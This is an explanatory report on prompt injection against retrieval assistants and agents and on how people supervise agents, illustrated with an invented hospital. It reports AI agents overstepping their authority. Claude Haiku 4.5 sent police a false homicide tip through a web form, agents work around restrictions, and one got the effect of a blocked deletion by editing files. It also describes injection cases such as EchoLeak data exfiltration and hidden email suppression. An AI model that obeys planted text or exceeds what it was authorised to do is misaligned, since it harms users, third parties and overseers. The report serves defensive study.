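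Anthropic had instructed the model not to sign in anywhere, open an account, give out personal information, buy anything or send anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A human tester with the same list would almost certainly have understood that a false witness statement was off limits. The model opened a page, generated a task that suited the page, and filled in the form, and each step was close to what it had been told to do.

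Anthropic attributes most of the other cases in the report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. In this case there was no restriction to work around, so training a model to stop at obstacles might not have prevented it, though it would deal with many of the other incidents.

The harm was small. Police told the Associated Press that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). That was luck, since neither Anthropic nor the police had done anything to stop the tip. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its logs only on September 28, more than two months after the model sent it.

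## What can hostile text do to each kind of system?

Someone who can place text where a retrieval assistant will read it may be able to falsify its answers and, in some products, leak data through them. The same text can lead an agent to change a record, send a message or make a payment. Agents can also overstep without an attacker. In AuthorizationBench, ordinary pressures led to more overstepping than malicious text did (23.5% against 17.6%), but an attacker can choose which harm to cause.

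### Why models confuse data with instructions

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately. Models have no such separation. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens. Developers can put labels around a document and train the model to treat its contents as information only. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow them.

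A model can't ignore every instruction in a document, either. The invented hospital's guideline consists of instructions, such as "wait two days", and the doctor wants her agent to follow them. The model has to judge which instructions the user would want followed, and an attacker can write ones that look like they belong in the document.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described an indirect attack, in which a third party places hostile text in a web page, email or file that the system later retrieves for someone else. People had at first assumed that the attacker would be the user, typing into the system directly. The paper demonstrated the indirect attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and compared reading untrusted text to running a stranger's program.

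### Planted text in a retrieval assistant

The simplest attack, called document poisoning, uses false information and contains no instructions. If someone gets a document with a false waiting time into the hospital's index and the search returns it, the assistant may repeat the figure and cite the document. As with an outdated guideline, checking the answer against its source will not reveal the error.

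Greshake and colleagues describe how planted instructions can also make summaries misrepresent a document, hide particular sources or contain undisclosed advertising. Bing Chat, which could run its own searches, sometimes looked for evidence to support a planted claim, though perhaps only after the user had asked it to justify the claim. An agentic RAG system can therefore gather support for a falsehood, whereas a fixed pipeline has only one set of passages.

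How easily an attacker can plant text depends on what the system reads. Anyone can publish a web page or send an email, but changing the hospital's guideline requires access to the hospital's files, so a retrieval assistant that reads only this guideline is hard to attack this way.

### EchoLeak

A system that can only read and answer may still leak data. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a person's work email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case from public reports. Although Copilot could not send email, an outsider could extract data by emailing an employee a message with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search could retrieve that message along with internal documents. Copilot then wrote confidential details into its answer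 in a form that made the program displaying the answer send them to an outside server. The employee didn't have to click anything, and the answer did not mention the email.

The attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, its removal of outside links from answers and its restrictions on which sites the display could contact. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before it became public in June, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it against a real victim.

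Reddy and Gujral present EchoLeak as the first practical case of data theft by prompt injection. That is doubtful, because Willison lists 13 earlier findings of injection in commercial products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Anthropic's iPhone app in December 2024. EchoLeak may still be the first case that needed no click. It also shows that a system without tools for sending data can still send it. Whether the hospital's retrieval assistant is really read-only depends partly on what its chat window loads from the internet when it displays an answer.

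### The same text in an agent

An attacker can do more with an agent than with a retrieval assistant because the agent has tools. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, illustrate concealment with a scenario from a public competition. A user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and one of the emails is a marketing message with planted text. The text causes the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. A log of the agent's tool calls would show that it marked the email as read, but few users read such logs.

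In the invented hospital, the planted text could be in an outside referral letter, which the agent reads as part of the patient's record. The text could lead the agent to put a wrong dose in the draft order, which the doctor might catch, or in the message to the patient, which nobody checks.

Memory can make the damage last longer. If the agent saves a note that this ward restarts blood thinners on the day of surgery, the note could affect later patients even after someone deletes the letter it came from. With a retrieval assistant that keeps no memory between sessions, removing the poisoned document from the index ends the problem. Greshake and colleagues anticipated attacks that persist in memory. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that different teams published four attacks on AI agents within ten days in July 2026, one of which used poisoned memory. OpenAI's *Agent security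 in the enterprise* (2026) recommends that companies isolate and review stored memory so that it cannot silently redirect sensitive actions.

Attackers can also reuse the same text with little effort. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise every agent that summarizes it. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools to attack agents this way.

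### Three conditions for a serious attack

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these blocks the theft. Companies that fixed such flaws usually removed the agent's way to send data out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this test to cover harmful actions as well as theft. The second column of the table below lists Meta's three properties. An agent should have no more than two of them in one session. If it needs all three, it should not run without a person or another reliable check approving its actions.

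| | Meta's property | Hospital's retrieval assistant | Hospital's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Processes untrusted input | No, if only trusted staff can edit the guideline | Yes, because the record contains letters from outside |
| B | Can access private data or sensitive systems | Only the patient details that the doctor types in | Yes, the patient's record and laboratory results |
| C | Can change things or communicate externally | No, if the chat window loads nothing from outside | Yes, through the draft order and the message to the patient |

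The retrieval assistant passes comfortably, but two small changes could make it fail. If the hospital indexed its whole shared drive, including letters from outside, the assistant would have both A and B. If its chat window also loaded outside images, it would have C as well. Roughly this combination made EchoLeak possible. Agentic RAG can also have all three properties, because a search of the public web sends the model's query, and any private details in it, to an outside service.

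The agent has all three from the start. The doctor already checks the draft order, so the simplest way to meet Meta's rule is to have her approve the message too. Restricting the messaging tool to this one patient would stop a thief from receiving the record, but the patient could still get a false dose. The hospital could also split the work. Meta suggests that an agent may start with internet access and no private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The hospital's agent could search outside reference sources first, then go offline, read the record and prepare a draft.

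Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover false information in an answer, so a retrieval assistant can satisfy the rule and still repeat a poisoned waiting time. The rule also permits some harmful actions. An agent that can read web pages and submit forms but has no private data has only A and C, yet planted text could make it send the police a false tip, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did without any attacker. Approval offers no protection if the person approves without reading. Even careful approval, OpenAI points out, does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive data or block other routes by which the data could leave.

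### How often attacks succeed

Dziemian and colleagues ran their competition with AI companies and government institutes in Britain and the United States. 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts (about 3%) succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and did not reveal it in its final reply. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

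Participants could see the agent's conversation with the user and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely have these advantages, so the researchers treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. However, a real attacker might adapt over several turns, which the competition did not allow.

Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competition, has since tested newer models on 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic published these results in September 2026:

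| Model | Attacker succeeds within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The strongest model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, although Gray Swan did the testing.

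Repeated attempts matter because planting text costs so little. If attempts on Opus 5 succeeded independently at 0.4% each, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − (1 − 0.004)¹⁵ ≈ 0.058

That is 5.8%, a little above the measured 4.8%, possibly because the successes cluster in a few weak scenarios.

Other tests found higher rates. In *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark whose models included some as old as Claude 3 Haiku, attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of runs and made the agents worse at their assigned tasks. In OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6, attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often than attacks typed directly into the chat, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Direct attacks are therefore a poor guide to an agent's weaknesses.

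### Why one success rate is not enough

The result depends at least as much on the attacker as on the model. In separate tests, Gray Swan used an automated attacker on coding agents in 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reported the first row below in July 2026 and the other two in September. All three rows are for Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning. "Probes" are filters that inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them.

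| Test | Successful attempts without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| July | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| September, original attacker | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| September, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 18.21% |

The stronger attacker, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios, even with the probes on. Anthropic describes the test as very permissive, because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it was tested on. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they target. Still, a company that saw only the July figure could easily have concluded that the problem was almost solved.

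The smaller rise, from 0.56% to 2.68%, has a different cause. In September, Anthropic also ran its classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity requests, which pass some requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that resists injection less well. In the stronger attacker's test of Fable 5.1, 56.87% of attempts succeeded without probes, and every success came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable, since the classifiers may have diverted the most aggressive attacks. But the cybersecurity safeguard weakened the protection against injection, and testing Fable 5.1 alone would have missed the problem.

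### Filters and training

Filters are easy to add to an existing system, and the probes in the table reduced the stronger attacker's success rate by about four-fifths. The trouble is that the attacker can try again. Willison is scornful of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If a filter misses 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting past it within 14:

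1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

Filters also raise false alarms. A filter that flags commands will flag text throughout a clinical guideline, and if a hospital loosens the filter to let the guideline through, attacks may get through too.

A second layer can check what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In Anthropic's September test of browser agents, 2.64% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded with no added safeguards, and none of 1,100 succeeded in auto mode. However, the attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test shows little about attacks developed against auto mode itself.

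Developers can also train models on known attacks. However, Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may be mostly one attack repeated. The number of attacks used in training is therefore weak evidence that a model is protected.

### Permissions

Restricting permissions reduces what an attacker gains, but it does not help the model recognize an attack. Permission to read documents determines what planted text could expose, and permission to write them determines who could plant it. The hospital could let only two pharmacists change the guideline index and have each check the other's changes. This would take some staff time and delay urgent updates.

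The same approach does not work for the patient's record, since doctors need the letters that other clinics send. Microsoft faced a similar choice after EchoLeak and, according to Reddy and Gujral, reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. These options improve security, but Copilot may miss relevant information.

Least privilege, the principle of giving a system only the access its task requires, limits the damage further. The hospital's agent could be limited to one patient's record instead of the whole ward's and have no general email tool. But it will sometimes lack access it turns out to need, and a person will have to grant that access or finish the work. OpenAI recommends that the affected systems enforce such limits themselves.

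### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A stricter approach is to assume that some attacks will fool the model and design the system so that they still can't cause harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger any consequential action. It describes reliable guarantees as unlikely for general-purpose agents built on current language models, so its designs restrict what an agent can do.

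CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. Before reading any untrusted text, the model turns the user's request into a short program. Separate software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a policy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with sandboxing, which confines an agent to approved systems. If the sandbox allows email, planted text can still make the agent send out private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that particular message based on where its contents came from.

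For the hospital's agent, the program might have five steps: read the patient's drug and operation from her record, look up the waiting time, calculate the date, draft the order, and prepare the message. A planted sentence in a referral letter could not add a sixth step that sends the record elsewhere. It could still supply a false value, such as the wrong operation, which would make the calculated date wrong. But the software would record that the value came from an outside letter, and a policy could require the doctor to confirm it before it went into the order or the message.

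This protection makes the agent less adaptable. If the record shows that the patient has started taking a second drug, a fixed program has no step for checking whether the two interact, so the agent would have to stop and ask the doctor for a new request. Someone also has to write the policies, and if they require confirmation too often, the doctor ends up doing the work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that CaMeL writes its programs in a restricted version of Python, which still has features that make it hard to prove where information can flow. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

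Microsoft's FIDES also tracks the flow of information, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Designs like these suit routine work best, because its steps are known in advance. Restarting a blood thinner after a standard operation may be routine enough, but a patient with an unusual history would need either a more flexible agent, which is more exposed to planted text, or more of the doctor's time.

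## Can a person still supervise the system?

When an agent isn't allowed to act alone, a person has to decide. For example, CaMeL's policy requires the doctor to confirm a value from an outside letter. Whether this makes the agent safer depends on how well she decides. In the largest test so far, people approving an agent's commands caught fewer than one in seven of the dangerous ones. People do better when requests include more information and when they have answered fewer of them already.

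### Four forms of supervision

A person can check a system's answer before using it, approve each of its actions, approve its plan, or watch it work and interrupt. These four forms of supervision compare as follows in the invented hospital.

| Form | What the doctor sees | How much time she has | What she can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an answer before using it | The answer, and the cited passages if she opens them | As much as she gives it, because nothing happens until she acts | Everything, since she can ignore the answer |
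| Approving each action | The next step, such as "send message to patient", usually without the steps that led to it | The agent waits, but each request interrupts her other work | She can refuse this step, but the steps she has already approved stand |
| Approving a plan | The list of steps before the agent takes any of them | The agent waits, and asks only once | Anything in the plan, but not a later departure from it |
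| Watching, with the power to interrupt | Each step as it happens | Seconds, and sometimes less | Steps still to come, and past ones that happen to be reversible, such as the draft order |

A retrieval assistant needs only the first form of supervision. When a person checks an agent's finished work, the agent has already acted. Watching the agent work doesn't guarantee that a person can intervene in time either, because a hospital's agent can send a message to a patient faster than a person can read it. Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose agent deleted her email, saw what was happening but could not stop it from her phone.

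People who work with agents combine these forms of supervision. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before a task began, planned together with the agent, monitored it as it ran and reviewed the result. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect supervision, and took shortcuts such as treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of software practitioners, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a similar mix. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected an agent while it worked, and 52.3% said they checked the result afterwards.

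### From approving to watching

As people gain experience with an agent, they approve fewer of its actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, analyzed how people used Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent run without asking, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used the agent around 10 times. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

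Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by stepping in when something goes wrong rather than approving each step. That is plausible, though there are other possible explanations for the data. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some new users may not have changed the setting yet. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

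People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but none of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about stopping a dangerous action. A rising rate of interruptions shows that people are paying some attention, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous actions they miss.

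Agents also become harder to watch as they work for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. In a separate sample of tool calls from other companies' software, people appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. These percentages are estimates by a model that tended to overstate human involvement.

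Agents can take over part of this work by pausing to consult the user. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped less in runs where they consulted the user. But relying on these pauses makes supervision depend on the agent's ability to detect when user input is needed.

These findings come mainly from software development, where people can test a change before releasing it. In a hospital, checking whether a restart date is right takes much the same knowledge as working it out. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift towards watching may be slower or take a different form in fields like medicine.

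### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions, most of them harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

Neither figure proves that people reviewed actions carelessly or plans carefully. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also have approved 97%. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found a danger in it. Still, the difference suggests that people read plans and form an opinion of them, which they seem to do less often with single commands.

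A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, only 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

Anthropic tested people's attention directly in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom it paid through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed.

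The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the classifier let through. If every command had gone to both, the share stopped would have been

(937 + 6) / 1,053 ≈ 89.6%

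So adding the person to the classifier would have raised the share by less than one percentage point.

The testers also got worse during a session. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can explain this decline, but not why testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands near the start. Some may not have understood the commands. Others may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, which can affect early requests as easily as late ones.

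A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Among those in auto mode, 2.4% did.

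Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it gains if people let its agents run for longer. The experiment is still fairly strong evidence because the testers and the classifier reviewed the same commands. Its main weakness is that the testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer might check a command more carefully if it could erase her own work. The harm rates are weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, and those who approved manually may have been doing riskier work. The rates also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

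### Why more requests can mean less safety

If attention runs down, a system that refers more actions to a person can end up less safe than one that refers fewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument about the software that decides which actions a person must review. The rates from Anthropic's experiment can illustrate it. Suppose that one system refers every dangerous action to a developer, along with so many harmless ones that she stops only 5% of the dangerous ones. Another refers half of the dangerous actions and few harmless ones, so that she stops 17% of those she sees:

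1 × 0.05 = 5%  and  0.5 × 0.17 = 8.5%

The second system shows her only half of the dangerous actions, yet she stops more of them than she does with the first. The best number of referrals depends on how well the software identifies risky actions, and people do not fully agree on which actions are risky. When reviewers labeled 125 agent actions as risky or not, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

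### What an approval request leaves out

Even an attentive person can judge only what an approval request shows. In a collection of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A user who approves a command to run a setup script, for example, also approves whatever the script contains.

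Sometimes an agent's next step looks harmless because the danger lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

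The researchers asked 80 volunteers to act as reviewers, each using one of four designs. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
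| Also the user's original instruction and a log of all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Rearranging it may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

Better requests take longer to judge. A person who answered 100 requests a day at 33 seconds each would spend 55 minutes on them, compared with 27 minutes for the short descriptions. Even with the best design, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

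Even with the shortest description, these reviewers refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the share in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks differed, but reviewing was also these reviewers' only job, and they judged just 12 requests, half of which were unsafe. A developer working on a project or a doctor on a ward round is in a situation more like that of the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

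In the hospital, a short request might read "Send restart date to patient?" A better one would show the date, the passage it came from, the patient's operation and the doctor's instruction. She could then see that the passage concerns minor surgery, but her patient had a major operation.

### How automatic approval works

Someone who is tired of approving actions can let a model do it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 permission systems from research and open-source projects and examined five commercial agents. It found that automatic review was often the commercial products' only alternative to constant requests. Users could not always control this review and could learn little about how it decided. Claude Code's version, auto mode, became the default on several plans in August 2026. It is now the standard starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according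 to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process, which sorts each action in three steps.

1. Tools that can only read go ahead without a check, as do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
2. Changes to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because a developer can usually review and reverse them.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, a language model that decides whether the user has authorized the action. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about what the first one blocked.

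The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This keeps the agent from arguing for a bad decision and keeps text planted in a web page from reaching the classifier. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the person.

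In Anthropic's first tests, the full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorized by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

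Anthropic calls the classifier a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step back for anyone who carefully reviews every action. Both this account and the August post recommend human review for high-stakes changes.

### When permission is ambiguous

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode. The researchers wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were not, and examined 253 actions that the agent took to change something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

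Part of the reason was that 36.8% of all actions were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting something, it often got the same result by editing a file. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions it reviewed and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones.

Ji and colleagues say this does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used different kinds of work. It also does not contradict the 89% that auto mode blocked in the August experiment. Those commands were clearly dangerous, so the classifier could recognize them from the text alone. Ambiguous cases are harder because the same action can be right or wrong depending on what the user meant. Suppose the doctor tells her agent to "stop the old prescriptions", and the record contains two of her own and one from a cardiologist.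 The command to stop the cardiologist's prescription looks just like the commands to stop hers, and only the doctor knows whether she meant to include it.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) showed that much of the problem comes from this missing information. The study ran the same 128 requests, along with others that contained planted text, through newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The products' automatic checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went too far. For 132 of the 143 such actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

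Stronger models did not solve this. Codex and Qwen Code missed at least as many unauthorized actions with a stronger model. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block. The researchers got much better results by stating the limits of the agent's permission in each request, for example that it could delete only files belonging to a particular user and project. The checkers then missed 8–26% of the same actions, down from 67–92%, and blocked fewer authorized ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with these limits stated, they proposed no unauthorized actions in 384 runs.

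The researchers took those statements from the test's answer key, so they were more complete than most users' would be. Stated limits also don't determine every decision. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible.

Together, these results suggest dividing supervision between software and people. Software can detect commands that would be dangerous no matter who gave them, and fatigue doesn't affect it. People are more useful for explaining what they meant, which software often can't determine.

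### Does supervising an agent wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer," which they see as a deeper problem than tired users.

They argue that a supervisor has to know the subject, follow what the agent is doing and be ready to question it. Agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and interrupt with mostly routine requests, so people start deciding quickly and out of habit. They also get less practice at the work itself. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an "irony of automation", observing that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails. A doctor who has signed an agent's orders for two years without working out a restart date herself may no longer notice when the agent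 gets one wrong.

Developers may train agents on users' approvals, treating each approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, this training could push agents to produce more output of that kind, which would make supervision worse without anyone intending it.

Some of these steps have stronger evidence than others. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about attention, since the testers missed more as their sessions went on, but it did not test whether people lose skill over months or years. For that claim, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into other kinds of automation and on early studies of AI use, including one that measured brain activity while people wrote essays. They present the training loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened. Experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often,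 which is some evidence against the idea that experience simply makes people passive.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people using a search engine only judge its results, whereas people using an agent must authorize actions in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up. Another objection is that clearer explanations and logs would be enough. They reply that such tools help but still rely on the reader's attention. Hossain and colleagues' study supports this reply, since better information cut unsafe approvals by more than half but still left many. A third objection is that better-aligned models will make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this, and that training on the ratings of inattentive people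 could make matters worse.

Their remedies involve both the product and the workplace. A doctor could write down the restart date she expects before the agent shows its own. She could regularly do some cases without the agent and hand over to a colleague before she tires. The hospital could also plant known errors in the agent's drafts, much as Anthropic did with its testers, to measure how often its own doctors catch them instead of relying on a figure from software developers. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring supervisors this way is also workplace surveillance, and a hospital that used the results to judge its doctors could lose their cooperation.

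### Plans, boundaries and exceptions

If people are bad at approving hundreds of small steps, one option is to stop requiring it. Anthropic argues that people don't need to approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval for everything would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. Their remedies include limiting what an agent may do alone and letting people review a finished unit of work as a whole. Supervisors would then concentrate on the plan, the limits and the exceptions.

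People seem to read plans. A plan also lets the doctor correct a misunderstanding before it has consequences, for example by striking out the message to the patient. But the agent may not follow its plan, although some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated plans as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. Approving a plan gives much more protection if the software also prevents the agent from departing from it, as CaMeL does.

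The exceptions that still go to a person may be rare enough to keep her attention. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled from other companies' software were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked before each irreversible action would ask about four times in 500 actions. A model made the estimate, and about half of the sampled calls were for software development. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending a person the cases that software cannot decide. Their monitor tracks which data went into each file and blocks actions that would break the user's instruction. With one of their test agents, it cut harmful effects from 52 to 6 in 120 runs that contained an attack. It reported some cases as unknown, and a person could decide those.

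Boundaries worked very well when Yang and colleagues supplied them, but less well when users had to write their own. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including emails, an airport trip and purchases. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

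One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to them, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
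|---|---|---|---|
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of these actions than the group that approved everything, and 14.5 points fewer than the group with automatic review. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests, but the time saved, after accounting for the time spent writing the rules, could be due to chance.

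The rules failed mostly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left them to decide later. Of the 148 actions beyond the task that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and rules automatically allowed the other 15. For private information, "never" would have blocked every unwanted action and no useful one, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants could not have known this in advance, so "ask" was a reasonable choice, but it meant they still had to judge individual actions, which the rules were meant to spare them.

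It is less clear why they then agreed to 67% of the requests that went beyond the task, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Some of the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so received no request, which would raise the approval rate among the rest, but this cannot be the whole explanation. For the lounge pass, 31 of 35 people still got the request, and 19 approved it. Even if the other four had been asked and had all refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 32% in the group asked about every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's experiment did not test this. Participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well they were protected.

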